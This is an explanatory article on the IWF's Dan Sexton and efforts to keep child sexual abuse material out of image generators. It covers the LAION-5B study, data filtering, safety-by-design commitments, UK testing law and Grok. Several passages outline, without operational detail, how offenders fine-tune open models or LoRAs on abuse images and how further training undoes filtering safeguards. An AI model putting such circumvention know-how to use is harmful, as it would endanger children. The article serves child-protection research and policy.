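# Dan Sexton's calls on AI developers for safety by design and clean training data

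## Who Dan Sexton is and what he has asked of AI developers

Dan Sexton is the chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and coordinates its removal. CSAM means images and videos of child sexual abuse, including AI-made ones that the law treats as such. Since 2023 Sexton has spoken for the charity about offenders who make CSAM with image generators, AI systems that turn a written description into a picture. He and the IWF want AI developers to keep CSAM out of the images they train their systems on, and to build and test safeguards before they release a product. They also want models made for abuse removed from the websites where people share AI models.

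### The IWF and Sexton's job

The IWF was founded in 1996. Wired-Gov's profile *Internet Watch Foundation (IWF)* credits the charity with reducing the share of the world's known CSAM hosted in the UK from 18% to less than 0.1%. Technology companies fund the IWF as members, alongside grant-giving bodies and the public, according to its *Chief Executive Officer Recruitment Pack*. Those members include AI developers. This gives the IWF access to the companies, but it also means that Sexton is making demands of an industry that helps pay for his department.

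The IWF has legal permission to view, assess and keep illegal images, as it explains in *Harm without limits* (2026), its report on AI-made abuse material. An ordinary company cannot simply collect such images to study them, and AI-made CSAM is illegal in the UK whether or not it looks like a photograph. From the images its analysts confirm, the IWF makes hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let a computer recognise a known image without anyone viewing it. A developer that wants to search its own data for known abuse images needs someone to supply a list of these hashes. The UK government has also moved to let designated bodies test AI models, and the IWF's legal permission makes it an obvious candidate.

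Sexton joined the IWF in February 2021. According to his staff profile, the IWF's *Dan Sexton*, he is responsible for information technology, cybersecurity and software development, and for the team that checks the quality of the charity's datasets. His engineers work on IntelliGrade, which staff use to assess images, and on Report Remove, which lets under-18s in the UK report sexual images of themselves. He previously ran computing services for the engineering department at the University of Cambridge. Much of what he says about AI concerns the points in a system where someone can still stop something.

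### How much AI-made material the IWF has found

In 2025 the charity's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. IWF gives the rise in videos as 26,385%. The percentage is so large mostly because the starting figure was tiny, but the increase is still substantial. Of the AI-made videos, 65% fell into Category A, the most severe class in UK law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos that did not involve AI.

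The 2025 total included 4,586 still images, a figure that also appears in the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the press release for its March report, puts the growth in the combined total at 14%. That implies roughly 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. If the two years' counts are comparable, the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose sharply.

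They have since gone back up. IWF (2026) announced that its analysts had found more AI-made images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The half-year count was 6,310, which BRF Nachrichten's *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz* (2026) compared with 4,512 for the whole previous year, a rise of 40%. (With the 2025 figure of 4,586 given above, the rise is 38%.) The half-year count is also nearly as high as the estimated number of stills for all of 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) pointed out that the new figures leave out video, so we can't tell from them whether the steeper of the two trends has continued.

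AI-made material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. It received 491 reports containing realistic AI-made CSAM in 2025, up from 193, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). It confirmed 312,030 reports of all kinds that year, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so the AI share was about one report in 635. The counts of reports and images differ so much because one report can lead to a page with many images.

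All of these figures count only what analysts found. The IWF calls the observable material "only a partial view", because offenders also keep models and images on offline devices and exchange them over encrypted connections. The counts also depend on where analysts look. *AI* (2023), an announcement for the IWF's podcast, reported that in 2023 analysts found more than 10,000 AI-made images on a single dark web forum, and that almost 2,600 of them showed abuse indistinguishable from real photographs. That is about a third of the number of realistic images the IWF assessed in all of 2025. A rising count is good evidence that there is a lot of material, but weaker evidence of how fast the true amount is growing. The counts also don't measure the number of children, since the same child can appear in many images.

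### How an image generator learns, and who controls it

An image generator consists mainly of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Its training data are pictures that developers gather from the internet, together with a written description of each. A training program adjusts the weights over a huge number of these examples until the system has connected words with shapes, colours, textures and objects. When a user types a request, called a prompt, the software breaks it into small pieces and matches them to those learned concepts.

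The system can also combine concepts that never appeared together in its training data. The IWF warns that a model that has learned about children and, separately, about sexual activity may be able to combine the two unless effective safeguards prevent it. Removing CSAM from the training data therefore removes one source of the model's ability to produce it, but possibly not the only one.

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so people who want one for a narrow purpose usually take a finished model and train it further on a small set of examples, producing a fine-tune. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this cheaply by leaving the original weights untouched and training a small number of extra ones, which are stored in a separate file. The file works only with the original model, whose output it changes. Hobbyists make LoRAs to imitate a style of drawing. Offenders have made them from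 images of abuse victims, including a survivor, now in her twenties, whom the IWF calls Olivia. LoRA files are small and work offline, so removing one from a website does not affect the copies people already have.

Who can intervene depends on whether the model is open or closed. A closed model, such as OpenAI's DALL-E, runs only on its developer's servers, so the company can refuse a request, inspect the picture before delivering it, or shut the account. Anyone can download an open model, such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, and run and alter it on a home computer, where the developer can't see what they do with it. Researchers and small firms value open models for the same freedom. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey defended open models in an interview in SACPA's *Paedophiles using open source AI to create child sexual abuse content* (2023), a reprint of a Guardian article.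 He argued that they keep a powerful technology from belonging to a handful of large companies. He accepted that some people would misuse them, and added that open software might also be part of the remedy.

### Sexton's statements, 2023 to 2026

The IWF confirmed its first AI-made cases in the summer of 2023, when it investigated 29 reports of suspected AI material over five weeks and confirmed seven. It announced the result in *Prime Minister must act on threat of AI*, which included a statement from Sexton about the charity's duty to protect children and a warning that synthetic images could make it harder to spot a real child in danger.

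Sexton described the problem that September in the Guardian article that SACPA reprinted. He said offenders on dark web forums were trading images, models and advice, and that the IWF believed they were using open software that they had downloaded and modified. He called this "a much harder problem to fix" and said the modified software had "been taught what child sexual abuse material is". He was referring to offenders' own fine-tuning, though the remark is easy to misread as an accusation that the original developers had trained on CSAM. The distinction matters for everything he later asked of developers, because they can clean their own training data but cannot control what images others add later.

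The same article quoted Ian Hogarth, then chair of the UK government's AI taskforce, who had warned a House of Lords committee that nobody can reverse the release of an open model: "Once it's out you can't put it back in the jar."

In October the IWF published its first full report on the subject, and Sexton spoke to the Associated Press. He told O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Child sex abuse images generated by AI risk flooding the internet*, that developers of closed models appeared to have had more success in blocking misuse. He added, "You can't regulate what people are doing on their computers, in their bedrooms." He then asked how to reach a point where people could not use openly available software to make such content, but did not offer an answer.

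The three demands in effect answer it. If nobody can supervise the home computer, the chances to intervene come earlier, when a developer chooses its training data, when it decides whether a model is safe to release, and when a modified model is shared on a public website. Stability AI's experience shows why acting early matters. The company added filters to later versions of Stable Diffusion, and its licence bans illegal use, but as O'Brien and Hadero noted, people could still get the older, unfiltered versions.

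Sexton made his claim about closed models cautiously and gave no measurements for it. Later evidence partly supports it. Analysts have seen members of certain dark web forums warn each other off AI services that run on company servers because the activity could identify them, and IWF still describes open models as offenders' tool of choice. This is evidence that being watched deters people, but it doesn't show that the companies' filters work. The developer of a closed model can block abuse, but Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, complains in the same report that some services have launched AI tools without adequate safeguards.

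On 5 December 2023 the charity released a podcast in which Sexton talked with Rebecca Portnoff, then head of data science at Thorn, an American organisation that builds technology to protect children. In its announcement, IWF listed the topics as responsible development, deployment and "the content itself that the AI is being trained on", but did not separate Sexton's views from Portnoff's.

Soon afterwards, in *Our CTO*, his signed piece for the IWF's 2023 annual report, Sexton welcomed discussions in government and industry about regulation and "safety by design", steps that he said would help to prevent the creation of illegal images "in the first place". Most of his optimism, though, was about the Online Safety Act, the UK law that he hoped would lead platforms to block images the IWF had already hashed. Hashing works well against old images that recirculate, but a newly generated image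 has no hash until somebody finds and assesses it, so image generators can always produce images that are not yet on the list. A year later, in *Tech R&D*, part of the IWF's 2024 report, he said the wider problem was "not something we can fix on our own".

Sexton took the case to Parliament on 27 March 2025 (UK Parliament, *Further to consider the Bill*, 2025). He appeared alongside Sharon Maciver before the committee of MPs examining the Crime and Policing Bill (TheyWorkForYou, *Crime and Policing Bill*). The bill proposed a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model built to generate CSAM. The IWF reported in its *Highlights of the year* that he welcomed the attempt to close loopholes in the law.

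By 2026, after three years of asking AI developers for protections, Sexton was also addressing families. That July the IWF and the National Crime Agency advised parents not to put photographs of their children on public display online. The IWF publicised the advice in *UK parents warned over posting images of children* (2026). Sexton, the charity's chief technology officer, told the press that he would be very cautious "because there is no protection", a remark collected in Bridgehead Communications' *chief technology officer at the IWF*.

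Sexton discussed the half-year figures with Channel 4 in September 2026. The IWF called him "our CTO, Dan Sexton" in a 30 September post that Pandey reproduced. On 10 November, the IWF advertised for a Chief Technology and Product Officer, an executive post leading both technology and products, but the vacancy is not evidence that he has left.

### Which demands are Sexton's own

Safety by design is the demand Sexton has made most clearly in his own words, though even there he was welcoming a discussion more than setting terms. The IWF has been blunter. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* calls for a legal requirement that AI products be safe by design, and Smith wants independent audits before and after launch. Pandey reported that Hannah Swirsky, the charity's head of policy, told reporters in autumn 2026 that companies must "build tools which cannot be abused this way".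 That is a higher standard than anything Sexton asked for in his 2023 interviews, and applying it to open models raises the difficulty he described in those interviews.

In September 2023, Sexton described offenders sharing AI models made for abuse, and in March 2025 he supported legislation on such models. He did not ask model-sharing sites to remove them in either of his two 2023 press interviews.

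He is less closely connected to the demand for clean training data. He talked about what modified models had learned and took part in a podcast that covered the subject. *Our CTO* looks back on 2023 without mentioning LAION-5B, the public image dataset in which a Stanford researcher reported finding CSAM that December. The explicit call for developers to filter their training data came in a March 2026 IWF blog post that Sexton did not write.

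## Keeping abuse material out of training data

Sexton had stated the principle behind that call more than two years earlier, in an interview for 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). He said there was "no reason" for images of child sexual abuse to "ever be in those datasets" used to train image generators. He argued that "if you put bad data in, you're going to get bad data out", and that the people in the pictures never expected a machine to be trained on their abuse. Sexton did not say how a developer should clean its data, and when he spoke nobody had yet confirmed that a major dataset contained such images. The evidence since then supports his argument about the people pictured better than his argument about bad output.

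### The Stanford study of LAION-5B

On 20 December 2023, David Thiel confirmed that AI training data contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research institute that studied harmful uses of technology. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), he searched LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used in part to train the Stable Diffusion models.

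LAION, the non-profit organisation that compiled the dataset, extracted the addresses of images and their short descriptions from Common Crawl, a wide-ranging index of the web. The dataset listed about 5.85 billion entries, each with a web address, a caption and some technical data, but contained no pictures. Developers who wanted to train a model on it had to run a program that downloaded the images, so they ended up with illegal files on their own machines. The legal status of the links was less clear, and 404 Media reported that no precedent settled who is responsible when a scraping tool collects illegal images.

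Most American institutions are not allowed to view CSAM even to confirm what it is, so Thiel needed a way to search for it without viewing it. He described his method to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. LAION's own software had scored each image for how likely it was to be unsuitable for work. Thiel sent the addresses of the highest-scoring images to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture, computes its hash and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Stanford's computers downloaded nothing in this step. The matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), where staff who can legally view such material removed the false matches.

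Thiel then used the confirmed entries to look for others with similar content and found hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. For images not on any list, his team used a classifier made by Thorn, which estimates how likely an image is to show abuse, and passed the highest-scoring images to C3P. The team also compared fingerprints already stored in the dataset with a database from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of CSAM in the United States.

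News reports of the study gave different totals because they counted different things. 404 Media led with 3,226 suspected entries. Bloomberg Law's *Large AI Dataset Has Over 1,000 Child Abuse Images, Report Says* (2023) used the 1,008 that outside experts had validated. The remaining 2,200 or so were unconfirmed but could still be abuse material. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* mentioned only "hundreds" of known images, meaning those already in the databases of child protection organisations.

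Even the largest of these figures, 3,226, is only about one in 1.8 million of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries. The confirmed entries are about one in 5.8 million.

The study nevertheless called its count "inherently a significant undercount". Hash databases are incomplete and classifiers miss some material. Thiel also lacked LAION's original set of images, and about 30% of the addresses he checked were already dead, though developers who downloaded the dataset earlier might well have received those images. He told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what he had found. The range is a guess, but his reasons for expecting a higher number are sound.

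The study was more cautious than much of the coverage about how CSAM, at one image in 1.8 million, affected the model's abilities. It said this amount might not drastically change what a model could produce, because the model could already combine children with sexual activity, but that the material "likely does still exert influence". Its greater concern was repetition, since some of the images appeared many times. Thiel told 404 Media that this raises the chance of a model producing pictures that resemble the actual victims. The small proportion of illegal images also does not excuse a developer who holds thousands of them.

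### How a developer can filter a dataset

The simplest check is to compare each web address with a list of pages known to carry abuse images before downloading anything, and skip the matches. The IWF supplies such a list, updated twice a day. According to the IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, it included 260,699 different addresses during 2025 but only 6,923 on an average day, because the charity removes an address as soon as the criminal content has gone. These removals make the list more useful to a developer crawling the web now than to one cleaning a dataset gathered years ago. The list also can't catch a copy of the same picture at an address nobody has reported.

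Hashes deal with that problem because they identify the picture wherever it appears. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies of a file, while a perceptual hash, such as PhotoDNA's, can also match altered copies. By the end of 2025 the IWF's list held 3,224,085 hashes, including 317,101 added that year, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. A human assessor views every image before it goes on the list, so false entries should be rare. Matching is also fast. Image Intercept, a free IWF service for smaller companies that host users' content, checked more than 12.5 million images and videos in its first months and found over 16,000 matches.

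The IWF markets the hash list to AI companies for this purpose. Swirsky (2025), in *Global leaders and AI developers can act now to prioritise child safety*, recommended it as a tool to stop known images "being uploaded or used for training", and the IWF offers it for the same use in *Generative AI Model Providers*. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child safety organisation. Hash lists cannot catch abuse images that have not yet been identified.

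To find abuse images that are not on any list, a developer needs a classifier, which can flag pictures it has never encountered but will miss some abuse images and flag some harmless ones. Many developers already have classifiers for adult content, but Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year of its child safety initiative with AI companies, warned that these generic filters may miss signals specific to CSAM. It recommended specialised tools and expert review. In LAION-5B, most of the abuse images that investigators found had scored high on LAION's adult-content classifier, so discarding every high-scoring image would have removed most of those found. But Thiel had started his search among the high-scoring entries, which made him likelier to find such images, so his results give little indication of what the classifier missed.

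### LAION's withdrawal and the cleaned dataset

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the study appeared. It said it had applied "rigorous filters" before releasing them and was already working with the IWF to remove suspect content. LAION's staff had known the filters were imperfect. In a 2021 message found by 404 Media, the lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote of illegal images that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". LAION complained that it heard about the findings from the press a day before publication, when Stanford could have warned it weeks earlier. Thiel confirmed that he had not contacted LAION beforehand.

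Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel advised anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or work with intermediaries to clean them. He had begun the project hoping just to remove the bad entries, but anyone could compare the old and new versions of a public dataset, and the few thousand deletions would give them a list of abuse images.

Re-LAION-5B, which LAION released on 30 August 2024, got round this by hiding the dangerous deletions among tens of millions of harmless ones. In its account of the work, LAION (2024) said it had removed 2,236 links after matching the dataset against hashes from three suppliers. C3P provided 14 million hashes, which matched 1,129 entries. Thiel provided 3,114, which matched 1,714. The IWF provided 2.2 million, which matched 18. (The matches add up to 2,861, presumably because some entries were on more than one list.)

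The IWF's list matched only 18 of the 2,236 links, a low number for a list that the charity recommends for cleaning training data. A developer that relied on that list alone, used in the same way, would have left more than 99% of the links in place. This may be partly because LAION used exact hashes, which miss altered copies, and perceptual matching might have found more. LAION concluded that current filters are not reliable enough on their own, and it recommends that organisations building datasets from the web get lists from expert bodies such as the IWF and C3P.

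LAION also calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to material known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead. LAION is wrong to say that this number refutes claims of many thousands, because exact matching against lists can't detect altered copies or abuse images that nobody has catalogued. Thiel's larger count came partly from methods designed to find both. The number does show that LAION removed what its partners could identify by exact matching.

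Cleaning the dataset also did not change models already trained on the old version. "The majority of the harm is really in the models," Thiel told Hendrix.

### What the AI companies did

Stability AI responded to the study by saying that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B and later adjusted them to reduce remaining problems. It added that another company, RunwayML, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version that most concerned Thiel. The response is hard to assess because Stability AI did not tell 404 Media what it had filtered out. Thiel said the first models were trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including images of children, adult sexual content and the high-scoring material in which he found most of the CSAM.

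Several developers have since joined the IWF. It announced Stability AI's membership in July 2024 (IWF, 2024) and that of Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, in March 2025 (IWF, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere also joined in 2025, according to the IWF's *How We Work With Companies*.

IWF membership gives a company access to the hash list, but is weak evidence that the company has checked its training data against it. Only 54 of the IWF's more than 200 members subscribed to the hash lists in 2025. In its announcement, Stability AI described the list as a way to stop people uploading, sharing or hosting known images, and did not mention training. Thorn says leading AI companies filtered multiple training datasets for CSAM in the first year of its initiative, but the companies reported this themselves and Thorn did not check it.

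Outsiders mostly can't check the training data either. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it, and he suspected that other companies' datasets had the same problem to varying degrees. LAION's openness exposed it to public criticism that companies with secret datasets avoided, which gives developers a reason to keep their data secret. Thiel noted that later versions of Stable Diffusion had improved in some respects but that their developers disclosed less about the training. He wanted companies to open their datasets to public audit.

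### Whether clean data prevents abuse

Thorn says removing CSAM "isn't enough" because a model can combine concepts it learned separately. Thorn has recommended that developers also remove images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well filtering works by checking whether a model trained without pictures of children could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. They chose this harmless stand-in because they could not lawfully or ethically use actual abuse material.

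The first difficulty was identifying the images that showed children. The researchers tried more than 20 automatic methods, and the best detected 94% of these images. In a dataset of billions, the 6% it missed would amount to millions of images. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children, so a developer using it would discard a lot of useful data.

They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and had people judge the output. Filtering made the target image only slightly harder to produce, as a determined user needed a few more attempts. The children in the pictures also tended to look older. Further training on a small set of images removed most of the remaining protection, and the researchers found that this could work even if the original filtering had been perfect. They concluded that current methods of filtering out children give limited protection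 to closed models and none to open ones. Filtering also affected ordinary users, because it made the models worse at generating images of playgrounds and young women.

Glasses are an imperfect stand-in for CSAM. They are common in ordinary photographs, whereas a developer worried about CSAM can also filter out adult sexual content, and the experiment does not show how much harder that would make it to generate CSAM. Earlier attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Creţu and colleagues point out that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 used the scores supplied with LAION-5B to leave out the images rated most likely to be explicit, but researchers later showed that the model could still produce explicit pictures. They also cite an experimental model whose developers removed every picture of a person from the training data and then couldn't get it to draw people. Drastic filtering can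 therefore work, at least against people who only type prompts, but few customers would want an image generator that can't draw people.

In a larger experiment on unsafe data in general, *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator repeatedly on datasets in which the share of unsafe images, such as violence and nudity, ranged from zero to 9.6%. They used no CSAM. When they tested each model, mostly with prompts intended to provoke unsafe pictures, 16.6% of the output was unsafe with no unsafe training images and 26.4% with the most. The training data had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content, and filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. This is good evidence that filtering helps, but it left most of the problem in place. Even the strictest version, which discarded every image flagged by any of four classifiers, only reduced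 unsafe output to 13.6%.

These results do not show that the CSAM in LAION-5B made models much more dangerous. The smallest non-zero share of unsafe images that Friedrich and colleagues tested was 0.6%, roughly ten thousand times the share of suspected CSAM that Thiel found. If anything, the two experiments suggest that the lawful material matters more to a model's general abilities, because there is so much more of it. Sexton's argument about the victims does not depend on these results. Removing a child's picture keeps a developer from copying it and a model from learning that child's face from it, whatever else the model can do.

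*Pristine Models* (2026) tries to avoid the choice between safety and usefulness by training on unsafe images instead of discarding them. It confines the unwanted concepts to a part of the model that the developer can remove, while the rest keeps the general visual knowledge. Its examples of unwanted concepts are celebrities, copyrighted characters and weapons. The method could not apply to CSAM itself, which a developer is not allowed to hold, but it might apply to lawful adult material.

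Researchers disagree about how much filtering training data can do for open models. Friedrich, who works at Black Forest Labs, and colleagues consider it one of the more durable protections, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove filters on prompts or finished pictures but can't as easily change what the model has learned. In their tests, further training on entirely safe pictures raised the cleanest model's unsafe output from 16.6% to 25.3%, though it remained safer than models that had started with unsafe data. That experiment did not include anyone trying to restore what the filter had removed. When Creţu and colleagues tested this, the protection largely disappeared. Filtering may therefore reduce unsafe output among ordinary users of an open model, but the offenders Sexton described in 2023 were already training models on abuse images of their own.

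## Building and testing safeguards before release

Cleaning the training data only partly controls what people do with a model, so developers also need to build safeguards into the finished product and test whether they work. Sexton has supported this in general terms, while the IWF has made the detailed demands. Testing is difficult because, if a safeguard fails, the tester can end up with an illegal image.

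### Where a developer can still act

Besides filtering prompts and finished pictures, a developer can test the model before launch. Staff can try to make it produce forbidden material, a practice known as red teaming, and fix the weaknesses they find. The developer also decides whether to release the model's files, offer access through a website, or release nothing.

In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting hosted by Mozilla and Columbia University, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) noted that most closed models offered online include safety features such as filters on prompts and outputs. The company that runs the model can also fix a filter when somebody finds a gap in it.

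Very few of these safeguards remain once a model is downloaded, because a home user can leave out the filters. The developer's changes to the weights are included in the file, but the experiments by Creţu and colleagues showed the extent to which further training can undo them. Red teaming still helps if it leads the developer to change the model before release. The only measure a home user can't reverse is a decision not to release the files.

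### The Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network of people who work on responsible technology, launched voluntary commitments for AI companies. Google and the model-sharing site Civitai signed. Invoke, which sells software for running open models, joined that July.

In Thorn's *TrustCon 2024 Panel* (2024), Portnoff explained the nine principles the companies had promised to follow. During development, they would keep abuse material out of their training data, stress-test their models repeatedly, and mark AI-made pictures in ways that withstand attempts to hide their origin. At release, they would look for abuse in both prompts and outputs, evaluate models before hosting them, and encourage developers to document their child safety measures. Afterwards, they would remove abusive tools from platforms and search results, fund research, and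 fight CSAM on their services.

Emily Cashman Kirstein, who leads Google's public policy on child safety, told the panel that she liked the principles because they were not specific and left companies room to innovate. But this also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken one. A company can truthfully say that it stress-tested a model without revealing how or what the model produced.

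Devon Hopkins of Invoke said the company had made hashes of models known to produce CSAM, so that its software blocks them and directs the user to a self-help programme. The check also works in the version that people install on their own computers. Few safeguards reach home users in this way, although this one does not affect offenders who use other software. Invoke was also discussing with other open-model companies whether to remove children from training data. Hopkins pointed out that this would stop people from using the models to illustrate children's books, and that no single person in an open-source coalition can settle such a trade-off.

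Thorn reported in its first progress report, published in October 2025, that companies had blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and shown users millions of warnings. They had sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected CSAM, AI-made or not. Thorn concluded that safety by design works when companies apply it rigorously.

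That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The results rest partly on the companies' unverified figures. Even if every figure is right, a count of blocked attempts doesn't measure how many attempts succeeded. The count could rise because the filters improved or because more offenders were trying.

The report's criticisms are more persuasive, since the companies had little reason to exaggerate their own failings. Almost no open releases carried reliable marks of origin. Thorn said developers must apply the same safeguards to open models as to closed ones, including documented misuse testing. It said they should also research protections that still work after other people alter the model. Thorn also wanted independent evaluations, because internal teams overlook things, but warned that the law restricts who can handle CSAM.

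### Why testers risked prosecution

The obvious way to test a safeguard is to ask the model for abuse material, but if the safeguard fails, the tester has made an illegal image. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing", according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

Hanson (2025) told the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers also could not identify when their safeguards failed or verify that a fix had worked. Researchers can use a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did, but developers who do so have to guess how well the results apply to actual abuse material.

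### The UK testing defence

On 12 November 2025, the UK government announced plans to let ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test models (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). Authorised testers would have a defence if they produced illegal material in the process. Kerry Smith of the IWF said the change "could be a vital step" towards making products safe before release.

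The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests for CSAM. The amendment extended it to extreme pornography and to intimate images made or shared without consent. The amendment also added other child abuse content, such as advice on grooming, so the scheme can apply to chatbots as well as image generators.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows authorised testers to investigate whether someone made or adapted technology to create prohibited material, or to test whether an ordinary product can create it. The listed offences include possessing a model built for abuse, so a tester could lawfully keep and examine one.

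Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations that set up the scheme, but the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says ministers will choose the individual testers without a vote. That seems reasonable for a technical decision they may need to make quickly, although it leaves Parliament with little say over whether companies test their own products or outsiders do it. The government also promised that a group of experts would design protections against leaks of illegal content and look after the researchers' wellbeing.

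One scheme will cover the whole UK. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records the government's argument that separate powers for Scotland could produce different rules and leave testers unsure of their legal position. A committee of the Scottish Parliament replied that the two governments could have kept the rules consistent by coordinating separate legislation, but it accepted the power in principle.

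The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111 came into force on 29 June, giving ministers the power to create the defence by regulations. Testers have no new protection until ministers have made those regulations and authorised somebody. It is unclear whether ministers have taken either step or whether any testing under the scheme has begun.

### Permission to test and a duty to test

The defence helps a developer that wants to test its model, but section 111 doesn't require any company to apply for authorisation. The Act's new offence of making or possessing an abuse model is aimed at offenders. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the law, says this offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Neither measure penalises a company for releasing a general-purpose image generator that it never tested for CSAM.

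On the day of the announcement, Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, told the BBC that testing "cannot be optional" and that developers should have a legal duty to use the new provision (*UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, 2025).

The IWF took the same position in March 2026, when it asked for a dedicated AI Bill. Permitting tests, it wrote in the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), "is not the same as requiring them". It wanted the bill to include:

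- compulsory assessment of AI systems before they go on the market
- protections built in from the start that make abuse technically harder
- strong content moderation, with policies and technology to detect and prevent CSAM
- trusted datasets, including the IWF's hash and web address lists, to block known CSAM from training data

The first of these, compulsory assessment, would change the most. Many companies already moderate content or say they filter their data, but they could no longer choose whether to look for the problem. François and colleagues observed that where regulation is missing or unsettled, fear for their reputation often moves developers to adopt safety measures. That fear can also discourage testing, since a company that looks for failures may create a record of them.

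The IWF accompanied its demands with a survey of 2,204 UK adults by the polling company Savanta. It reported that 82% wanted the government to regulate so that AI systems are safe by design, and 78% agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms before putting a product on sale. Such high support for both ideas is unsurprising. The published results don't show how much cost or inconvenience the public would accept, or what people think should happen to a model that fails testing.

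The post leaves that last question open too. It sets no pass mark and doesn't name an examiner.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI offers through X and its own website and app, showed what can happen when a widely used AI system has weak safeguards. It runs on xAI's servers, so the company had all the controls that the developer of an open model gives up.

AI Forensics, a European organisation that investigates AI systems and online platforms, collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. About half of them showed people in minimal attire, mostly women. By 13 and 14 January the share had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The researchers took this as a sign of new safeguards on X. Their figures don't show which change made the difference, and some of the fall could have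 come from users asking for different things, though that alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop in two weeks.

Despite the improvement, people who used Grok's own website or app could still get much more explicit pictures than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images and videos of people who appeared to be minors, made with Grok Imagine, Grok's image and video generator. It reported them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French body that flags illegal content. An assessment before release would have to cover every way users can reach a model, since safeguards on one may be missing from another.

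These measurements mostly concern pictures of adults in revealing clothes, which are not CSAM. The IWF's finding on 8 January was narrower and more serious. It said it had found criminal images on the dark web, allegedly made with Grok, of girls aged between 11 and 13. Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the IWF described the images as "sexualized and topless" and had found nothing as clearly illegal from Grok on X. The fall that AI Forensics measured on X does not show whether people continued to make such images elsewhere.

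Grok nevertheless strengthens the IWF's case for compulsory testing. If half the pictures in a sample of 20,000 show people wearing very little, a small test before launch should have revealed the tendency. Testers could have used pictures of consenting adults without requesting anything illegal. The law on CSAM was an obstacle to other tests, but it can't be the reason this problem reached the public.

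### The argument over open release

xAI could change Grok after people complained. The developer of an open model can't do the same for copies that people have already downloaded, and this is why Ian Hogarth's warning about the jar still matters. He told the Lords committee in 2023 that open release makes it harder to deploy a system with precaution, in remarks that SACPA reprinted. He did not treat closed models as the simple answer, though. He also told the committee that they lacked transparency and could damage competition.

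Supporters of open models say that openness can make AI safer. François and colleagues argued that it lets independent researchers examine a system, lets people outside the original company build protections for it, and lets communities with different languages and cultures help decide what counts as harm. Firms that build on open models also keep control of their own safety tools, and don't have to worry that a supplier will change the model without warning. The paper has authors from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which have a stake in open models because they release or host them. But Thiel's study of LAION-5B showed that outside scrutiny is useful, and Rogoyski's point about the concentration of power also counts in favour of open release.

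François and colleagues also draw on the history of computer security, quoting the US cybersecurity agency's view that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who will often get hold of such tools anyway. The comparison works less well for image generators. When someone finds a flaw in open security software, users install the repair, but an offender has no reason to replace an image generator with a safer version.

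A better argument against restricting release is that one developer's caution may achieve little. François and colleagues reported that open models were performing nearly as well as the leading closed ones. Offenders who already have a capable model lose nothing when a company withholds a similar one. Withholding a new model matters more when it is clearly better at something offenders want, such as realistic video.

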